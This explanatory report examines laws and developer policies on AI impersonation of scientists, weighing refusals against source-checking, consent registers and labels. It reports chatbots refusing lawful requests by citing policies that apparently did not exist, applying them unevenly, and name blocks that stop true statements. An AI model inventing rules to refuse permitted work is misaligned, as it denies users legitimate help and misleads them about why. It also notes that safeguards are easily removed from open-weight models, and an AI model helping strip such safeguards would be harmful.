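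### The European Union's labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure, but not the consent of the person imitated. Companies that provide AI generators must mark their output so that machines can recognise it as artificial, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. A less intrusive disclosure is enough for evidently satirical or fictional works. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

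The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks.

Article 50 applies whether or not the scientist is famous, but it requires only a label. A seller could comply by disclosing that a video of a Ghent professor recommending a slimming remedy is artificial, although the professor could still object under national law. The experiments with warnings found that labels leave much of the persuasive effect in place.

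The duty to label text is narrower. It covers AI-written text published to inform people on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Ars Technica's story about Scott Shambaugh had a named reporter and an editor, so a similar article in Europe would probably need no label. The exemption depends on editors checking what they publish, and Ars Technica's editors did not check Shambaugh's quotations.

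### AI that poses as a clinician

Since January 2026 California has barred companies that develop or deploy AI from using titles or phrases implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice, and the state's licensing boards can enforce the rule. It targets chatbots with names such as "Doctor", and it would also apply to a product that answered patients as a real cardiologist without the cardiologist's involvement. It is less clear whether the rule covers a prerecorded TikTok video of an AI-generated doctor, because viewers are not using an AI product. OpenAI similarly forbids users to imply that its AI "holds professional credentials".

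Invented doctors in advertisements raise a different problem, because no real person is being imitated without consent. Since June 2026 New York has required advertisers to disclose when they knowingly use a "synthetic performer", an AI-made figure that viewers would not recognise as any real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first breach and $5,000 for later ones, which is small for a channel that earns tens of thousands of dollars.

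The table shows how far each of the main laws and proposals would reach.

| Law or proposal | False quotation in text | Cloned face or voice | Scientist who is not famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity, New York and California | Only if it helps to sell something | Yes, if it helps to sell something; California's rule on voice clones is unsettled | Yes, under both statutes |
| Defamation | Yes, if it harms her reputation | Yes, if it harms her reputation | Yes, usually with less to prove |
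| NO FAKES Act (bill) | No | Yes, if highly realistic | Yes |
| Denmark's proposal | No | Yes, if realistic | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Seldom, and only a label | Yes, but only a label | Yes |
| California's rule on AI clinicians | No | Only in an AI product that poses as a licensed professional | Yes |

### Finding someone to sue

Most of these laws are of little use without a defendant, and the people who make fake videos of doctors are seldom identified. The platforms that carry the videos are easier to find, but in the United States a 1996 law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, which rules out most defamation claims against them.

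The law has an exception for intellectual property, but courts disagree about whether it covers the right of publicity. The newsreader Karen Hepp sued Facebook after her photograph appeared in an advertisement for a dating service. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed her claim under Pennsylvania law to proceed. The federal appeals court that covers California, however, limits the exception to federal intellectual property law. An American doctor whose face appears in a paid Facebook advertisement may therefore have a claim against the platform in one state but not in another.

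## Should model developers refuse to impersonate named scientists?

Victims can seldom find the person who made a fake, so it would help if AI tools refused to make it. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests or add a filter that blocks them. But impersonation ranges from classroom exercises to forged videos, and a rule that suits one may be too strict or too weak for the other.

### One epidemiologist, four requests

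Imagine a living epidemiologist who studies whether healthy children need a Covid booster every year, which health authorities in different countries disagree about. She concludes in her papers that the benefit to healthy children is small but that children with chronic illnesses should have the booster.

A parent asks a chatbot what the scientist thinks. The chatbot finds her papers, reports both parts of her conclusion and links to the source. The main risk of a sourced summary like this is a mistake, such as leaving out the children with chronic illnesses. Few people would want the chatbot to refuse, since she published her work so that others could learn from it and the parent might turn to a worse source.

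A student preparing for a debate asks the chatbot to answer questions as the epidemiologist would, under a notice that the answers are simulated. The words in this labelled role-play are invented, but the student is their only reader and knows that. Bukingolts calls an imitation "contained" when the user is its only audience and "uncontained" when other people see it. The student could make it uncontained by posting a screenshot that leaves out the notice.

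A campaigner writing a news release asks the model for two punchy sentences in which the epidemiologist says no child should get a booster. The model writes them and puts them in quotation marks. The campaigner knows the epidemiologist never said them, but readers don't, and they may well believe the quotation because it exaggerates a view she really holds.

Finally, the campaigner uploads one of the scientist's lectures and asks for a clip of her saying the two sentences. The false claim is the same, but the clip also uses her face and voice, and people who know her may take it for a real recording.

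### The case for refusing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to outlaw "counterfeit people", meaning AI that passes for human, and called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (Daily Nous, *Dennett on AI*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports the proposal. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026), he calls for a ban on deepfakes of living people without their express consent, with exceptions such as obvious parody. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) applies Dennett's idea to individuals, arguing that a digital replica becomes a counterfeit of a person when it starts to speak on that person's behalf.

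These writers are concerned with deception in general, but the argument from consent applies directly to scientists. The epidemiologist has to accept that strangers will summarise, criticise and sometimes misunderstand her papers, but she has not agreed to let them write new sentences in her name. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, says in ScienceNews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan* that people should always get consent before making a language model of someone, although he notes that no law requires it.

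Most readers are also unlikely to spot a fabricated statement. With the philosopher Daniel Dennett's agreement, researchers trained a model on his writings and asked people to pick his real answer to a question from a list with four written by the model. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models*, participants averaged 1.2 correct answers out of five, when guessing would average one. Experts on his work were right about half the time.

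A larger study suggests that the imitation can seem more genuine than the person. Steffen Herbold of the University of Passau and his colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer questions from *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, as 112 people who had appeared on it, including politicians, journalists and medical experts. They showed the real and invented answers to 948 people in Britain. 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* reports that more than half rated the chatbot as more authentic than the person. The comparison was somewhat unfair, as Herbold acknowledged, because the real speakers were answering off the cuff on television. But readers of a news release also see only polished sentences and have no transcript for comparison.

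A false quotation damages the quoted scientist's reputation and misleads people who rely on experts' views to judge a dispute. Corrections only partly undo these effects, so it is better to prevent the fake than to correct it later.

An invented quotation with no label also has few honest uses. Someone who wants to know a scientist's view can read a summary of it, and a novelist can invent a scientist. The main exception is the press officer who drafts a quotation for a scientist to approve, which is common practice. A model could still write that draft and add a note in brackets that the scientist has not yet approved the words. A forger would delete the note, but a hurried writer who did not realise that the model had made up the quotation would see it.

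### Satire, teaching and debate practice

A broad ban on impersonation would hinder satirists, who invent quotations as part of their work. In August 2025, a federal judge in California found that a state law against deceptive election content "captures even constitutional deepfakes" (The Washington Times, 2025). The satirical site the Babylon Bee and others had challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

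That decision limits what the government can forbid. A private company may still refuse to write satire, although a law that forced it to refuse might well fail in the same way. Most satire doesn't need the protection, because it only works if the audience sees the joke. If a fake interview has the epidemiologist vaccinating garden gnomes, nobody will mistake it for her advice. Deadpan satire is harder, since the joke depends on a believable false quotation with no label. Refusing would hinder that kind of satire, but only modestly, because the satirist could still write the line without AI.

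Teachers have a better reason to want imitations. A class can question a simulated Marie Curie, and Bukingolts gives the example of a renowned physicist who has no time to appear in an educational video. The usual objection is that a simulation can teach false history. Museum visitors, for example, have been able to talk to an AI version of Salvador Dalí, whose answers are plausible speculation about what he would have said. A teacher can explain this, and a notice on the screen is easy to add, so the objection is compatible with labelled role-play but not with unmarked quotations.

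Telling people that a replica is not the real scientist may not remove all discomfort. *On pitfalls* describes a virtual reality replica of the linguist Noam Chomsky that answered spoken questions in a voice almost indistinguishable from his. Its makers said from the outset that it was not the real Chomsky, but the paper still calls it disturbing. The paper concludes that presenting a conversational AI without disclosing that it is one should be illegal, a rule this project would have satisfied.

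A student who prepares for a debate by arguing with an AI impersonating an epidemiologist harms nobody as long as the conversation stays private. But the Schwartz Reisman Institute points out that rehearsing a conversation with an accurate model of someone could help the user manipulate that person. The student may not need a named scientist anyway, since "a well-informed critic of yearly boosters" would be just as useful for practice unless the epidemiologist herself will be the opponent.

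### Research on misinformation

Herbold's study would have been impossible if GPT-4 Turbo had refused to imitate anyone. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) explains why researchers cannot always use invented people instead. To show that a simulation of social media is realistic, they have to compare its output with what real people wrote. A simulation that passes this test can also produce convincing posts in those people's names.

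*Clones in the Machine* (2025) suggests that universities treat digital cloning as research on human participants, which would require ethical approval and attention to consent. A developer could then exempt approved projects from its refusals. The approval process would slow research, and some of the people imitated would refuse consent, probably including those whose public statements most need study. But many experiments do not need a real person. Lee and Hameleers measured the effect of a fake doctor, and Clark and Lewandowsky measured the effect of a fake confession, both using invented people.

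### Refusals that go too far

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main technical argument against relying on refusals. They argue that whether a text is harmful usually depends on how people use it, which the model can't determine. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page, so a model would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing phishing emails. A request to draft an epidemiologist's quotation for a news release likewise looks the same whether or not the epidemiologist will see the draft.

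Blocks on names can be especially clumsy. In late 2024 ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to produce certain names, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Willison says in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that many of the people whose names were blocked had complained that ChatGPT had defamed them. Such a block prevents true statements about a person as well as false ones. If a developer protected the epidemiologist this way, the parent could not learn from the model what she thinks.

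Chatbots already decline some lawful requests on contentious subjects. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, sent 64 such prompts to each of eight models. All but one, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered at least 73% of them, and refusals were less common than in a similar test in 2024. The companies' written rules were still vague. Seven of the eight models were more likely to write abstract arguments than social media posts, so they already seem more cautious with text meant for an audience.

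These objections show that refusals have drawbacks, which a developer has to weigh against the harm they prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept this trade-off for nudes. A model cannot tell whether the person in an intimate image has consented, but they consider a blanket refusal worthwhile because refusing innocent requests does less damage there than it would with emails. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, similarly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others elsewhere.

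The trade-off can be written as an inequality. Let p be the share of requests that would end in deception, H the harm of each deception and B the value lost each time the model refuses an honest user. If refusing always prevents the deception, it does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

or, equivalently, when p exceeds B/(B + H). Suppose one deception does 20 times as much harm as one needless refusal. Refusing is then justified if more than one request in 21, or about 4.8%, is dishonest. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the figures only illustrate how the trade-off works. For sourced summaries, p is tiny and B is large, so refusing makes little sense. For unmarked quotations B is small, particularly if the model offers a paraphrase or a marked draft instead.

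### Models that anyone can run

Refusing does not always prevent the deception. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says safeguards are much easier to remove from these open-weight models than from closed ones. A forger can retrain the model or delete the code that blocks harmful uses.

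Withdrawing a model may not help much either. On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which could turn a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. By 5 September it had removed the code after finding that people had used the tool in unintended ways (Microsoft, 2025), but anyone who had already downloaded the code could keep it.

If only a fraction f of deceivers give up when a model refuses, while the rest use another tool, the harm prevented in the inequality falls to f × H. In the same example, if only one deceiver in ten gives up, refusing is justified only when more than a third of requests are dishonest. If the model also offers honest users an alternative that cuts their loss to a tenth, the threshold returns to 4.8%.

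It is unclear how many forgers refusals would deter. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated forgers remain a concern. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers could substantially reduce the harm from AI-made intimate images without a ban on powerful open-weight models. Fake doctors are a different kind of abuse, but their makers also seem to want quick and easy production, and many might not bother with a tool that was harder to use. Refusals would do less to stop false quotations, because campaigners can make those up without AI.

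The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris doubts that deepfakes are a radically new threat. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should We Do About AI Identity Theft?*, sceptics like him argue that people have long been able to manipulate media and that audiences should judge a recording partly by its source. This is good advice for a journalist, but it helps less when a friend sends a parent a clip of the epidemiologist, because the parent may think of the epidemiologist as the source and never learn who first posted the clip.

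### Which fakes a refusal would have stopped

The table applies two rules to some of the documented cases. The first is that a model refuses to attribute unmarked words to a real scientist, or to clone their face or voice, without their consent. The second is that it gives no quotation or reference without a source.

| Case | Refusing to impersonate | Requiring a source |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of Taylor-Robinson and Loeb | Would help if the maker's tool followed the rule | Would not apply to a cloned voice |
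| Biharprabha's quotation from Bender | Would not apply, because the site asked only for a news story | Would help |
| Quotations in Rosenbaum's book and Vandermeersch's newsletter | Would not apply, because both were using AI for research or summaries | Would help unless a person added the quotation marks |
| Nonexistent studies in the *Make America Healthy Again* report | Would not apply | Would help if a model supplied them |
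| Papers under the names of Spinellis and Topol | Little use, because a publisher can add the name afterwards | Would not apply |
| Grammarly's Expert Review | Would help, though the company itself made the imitation | Would not apply to advice without quotations |
| Invented doctors such as Claire Whitmore | Would not apply, because the doctor is not real | Would help with the invented studies |

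Refusing to impersonate named scientists would mainly affect deliberate fakes, and only when the forger uses a model that refuses. It would do almost nothing about the accidentally fabricated quotations and references that have embarrassed newspapers, authors and a government, because nobody asked for an impersonation in those cases.

### No quotation without a source

To catch accidental fabrications, a developer could have the product check quotations from real people word for word against the documents that the user supplied or the model found. If a quotation matches, the answer includes it with a link. Otherwise the answer has to give a paraphrase without quotation marks or a note that no source was found. The product would look up references in a similar way, and clearly labelled fiction and role-play would be exempt.

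The rule avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection because the model does not have to infer the user's intent. It is also only a minor inconvenience to honest users. Someone who asks for a famous remark without letting the model search may get a paraphrase, but that is better than a slightly inaccurate quotation.

The check can't stop someone from later putting quotation marks around a paraphrase, as Vandermeersch may have done. Once a website prints a false quotation, that quotation has a source, so the program should prefer the scientist's own papers and recordings to news articles. Exact words can also mislead without their context. The epidemiologist may well have written that the benefit to healthy children is small, and a quotation that stops there would pass the check.

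### Do contrarians get the same protection?

Scientists who disagree with most of their colleagues need at least as much protection as others, because readers readily believe that they said something extreme. The rules should not depend on whether their views are right. A model should decline to invent a quotation in which Avi Loeb declares that 3I/ATLAS is a probe, or one in which Richard Lindzen says he now accepts the mainstream view of climate change.

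Existing models do not always treat people alike. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published a study of how models handle political speech. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one criticising the Thai king or China's leader. Some models explained refusals by citing general policies against criticising named leaders. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, these policies did not seem to exist, and the models applied them unevenly.

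Models could likewise treat scientists differently depending on their views. A 2024 report by The Future of Free Speech, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, found from anecdotal evidence that chatbots would generally argue one side of a dispute but not the other. FIRE notes that the prompts included the theory that Covid came from a laboratory leak. A model would treat contrarians worse if it protected only mainstream scientists from invented quotations and refused to summarise only contrarians' real views. Developers could test for this by sending the same requests with different scientists' names and comparing the answers.

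Less famous people may also get less protection. In 2026 ChatGPT declined to write like the Malaysian novelist Ahadiat Akashah but still imitated Ramlee Awang Murshid and other living Malaysian writers, according to SAYS's *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers*. A developer's list of names would probably omit an epidemiologist known only to her colleagues. The source rule needs no list, because the program can check any quotation.

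Rules against inventing quotations from scientists should not shield them from criticism or give them the right to block an accurate summary of an embarrassing paper.

### Do the dead?

Dead scientists cannot consent to being impersonated, and *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), on replicas of people in Holocaust testimony, raises the question of whether next of kin should be able to consent for the dead. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. with OpenAI's Sora, the company said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness, and that estates could ask it to stop using a likeness. It also mentioned "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes*.

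This puts the burden on the family, which must know about the option and have time to use it. Most scientists do not leave an estate with lawyers. Critics in IBTimes UK's *After Martin Luther King Jr Deepfakes, Experts Ask* said that consent should not depend on fame or a family's resources.

Developers have not settled on a consistent policy. In mid-July 2026 ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but would still imitate dead ones, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026). By the end of the month it was also refusing requests for dead authors, and it told one user that Agatha Christie's works were still under copyright. The Next Web infers that OpenAI had extended the refusals to any author whose work is still in copyright. That does not fully explain why ChatGPT also declined to imitate Charles Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose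 books are out of copyright.

The case for refusing role-play weakens with time, as the people who knew the scientist die. A simulated Darwin in a classroom harms nobody, whereas a simulated Michael Mosley recommending a diet could distress his family and mislead viewers who trusted him. But a false quotation misleads readers just as much whether the scientist died last year or in 1882, so the source rule for quotations should not expire.

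### Consent, licences and labels

A developer could ask whether the scientist has agreed to a particular imitation instead of refusing them all. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* lists five conditions that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm set for an acceptable digital copy of a person: consent, some positive value, transparency, steps to limit harm, and a suitable context. The article argues that these conditions also need enforceable legal rights and data systems that can carry them out.

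A consent register could be one such system. Scientists would record whether they allow imitations and for what purposes, and AI tools would check the register before making one. The tools should assume that anyone who hasn't registered has not consented. Otherwise the register would protect only people who had heard of it, and Taylor-Robinson didn't have an account on the platform where his fake appeared. The register would also have to verify identities, or an impostor could consent in a scientist's name.

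Bukingolts proposes software that detects attempts to imitate a particular person and responds according to the risk. It might verify consent, show a warning, ask the user to confirm several times or limit use. This is gentler than refusing outright, but a user could disguise the request or switch to a service with fewer restrictions.

Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, also prefer to judge imitations by their context. Their framework takes account of harm and proportionality, and gives factors such as permission and transparency more weight in some fields than in others. Under this approach, a replica that gives vaccine advice could face stricter conditions than one that guides museum visitors.

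Licensed replicas show that consent can work in practice. Rebind, which makes interactive e-books, pays writers and scholars for original commentary on classic books. Times Higher Education reports that the philosopher John Kaag, a co-founder, spent 30 hours recording his thoughts about Thoreau's *Walden* and answers to questions about it. When a reader asks something, the software finds a relevant passage and returns the expert's own words. Other contributors include Margaret Atwood on *A Tale of Two Cities*, according to the University of Oregon's *Rebind*. Kurutz's *Now you can read the classics with AI-powered expert guides* reports that the company offered them "a handsome fee".

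Kaag told UMass Lowell, his university, that nobody could get the novelist John Banville to discuss *Dubliners* individually with 1,000 people, but that software lets 1,000 people explore Banville's commentary. He rejects Grammarly's defence that Expert Review was only "inspired by" the people it named, and accuses the company of "using named scholarly authority as a design choice". Rebind in effect follows the rule that every quotation needs a source. Its software might choose a passage that does not suit the question, but it does not have to invent one.

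The philosopher Peter Singer authorised a chatbot that composes new sentences in his name. In *Is that what I think like?*, Ghose (2025) describes how he built it from Singer's writings and revised it using Singer's comments. Singer found the answers accurate but the style wrong, and complained about the word "delves", which he never uses. By January 2025, users in 100 countries had exchanged more than 80,000 messages with it. Ghose had deliberately made the chatbot friendly, and a colleague who knew Singer thought it avoided confrontation more than Singer himself, who agreed.

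Singer approved the project as a whole, since he can't read every answer in advance. The risk may be acceptable in conversations about ethics, where users know they are talking to software. Rebind's method is safer for vaccine advice, because the epidemiologist would have said every sentence herself.

Licensing also carries risks for the person imitated. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, criticised two draft American bills because they would let a company control someone's name, voice and likeness forever. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, she argues that a later draft of the NO FAKES Act could still let a replica do things its subject did not know she had authorised. A scientist's licence should therefore be narrow, expire after a few years and let her withdraw. It should also name who is paying, because a vaccine manufacturer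 could license the epidemiologist's replica too, and readers would want to know that the endorsement, though genuine, was paid for.

Labels don't need the scientist's cooperation, so a law could require them everywhere. They work well for the student's role-play but much less well against a forger, who can strip the labelling out of an open-weight model, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

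Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the harm occurs, as email providers do when they filter out phishing. For a cloned face, that means platform checks such as YouTube's likeness detection, which work whichever model the forger used. These checks don't detect a false quotation in a news release, so an editor has to catch it by asking the epidemiologist quoted.

The two also point out that a company running a closed model can review an account's whole history. A single request for a doctor's testimonial looks innocent, but 40 requests in the names of 40 doctors look suspicious. Reviewing the history would be more likely to catch people who mass-produce fake endorsements than judging each request separately, though the company would have to examine its users' conversations.
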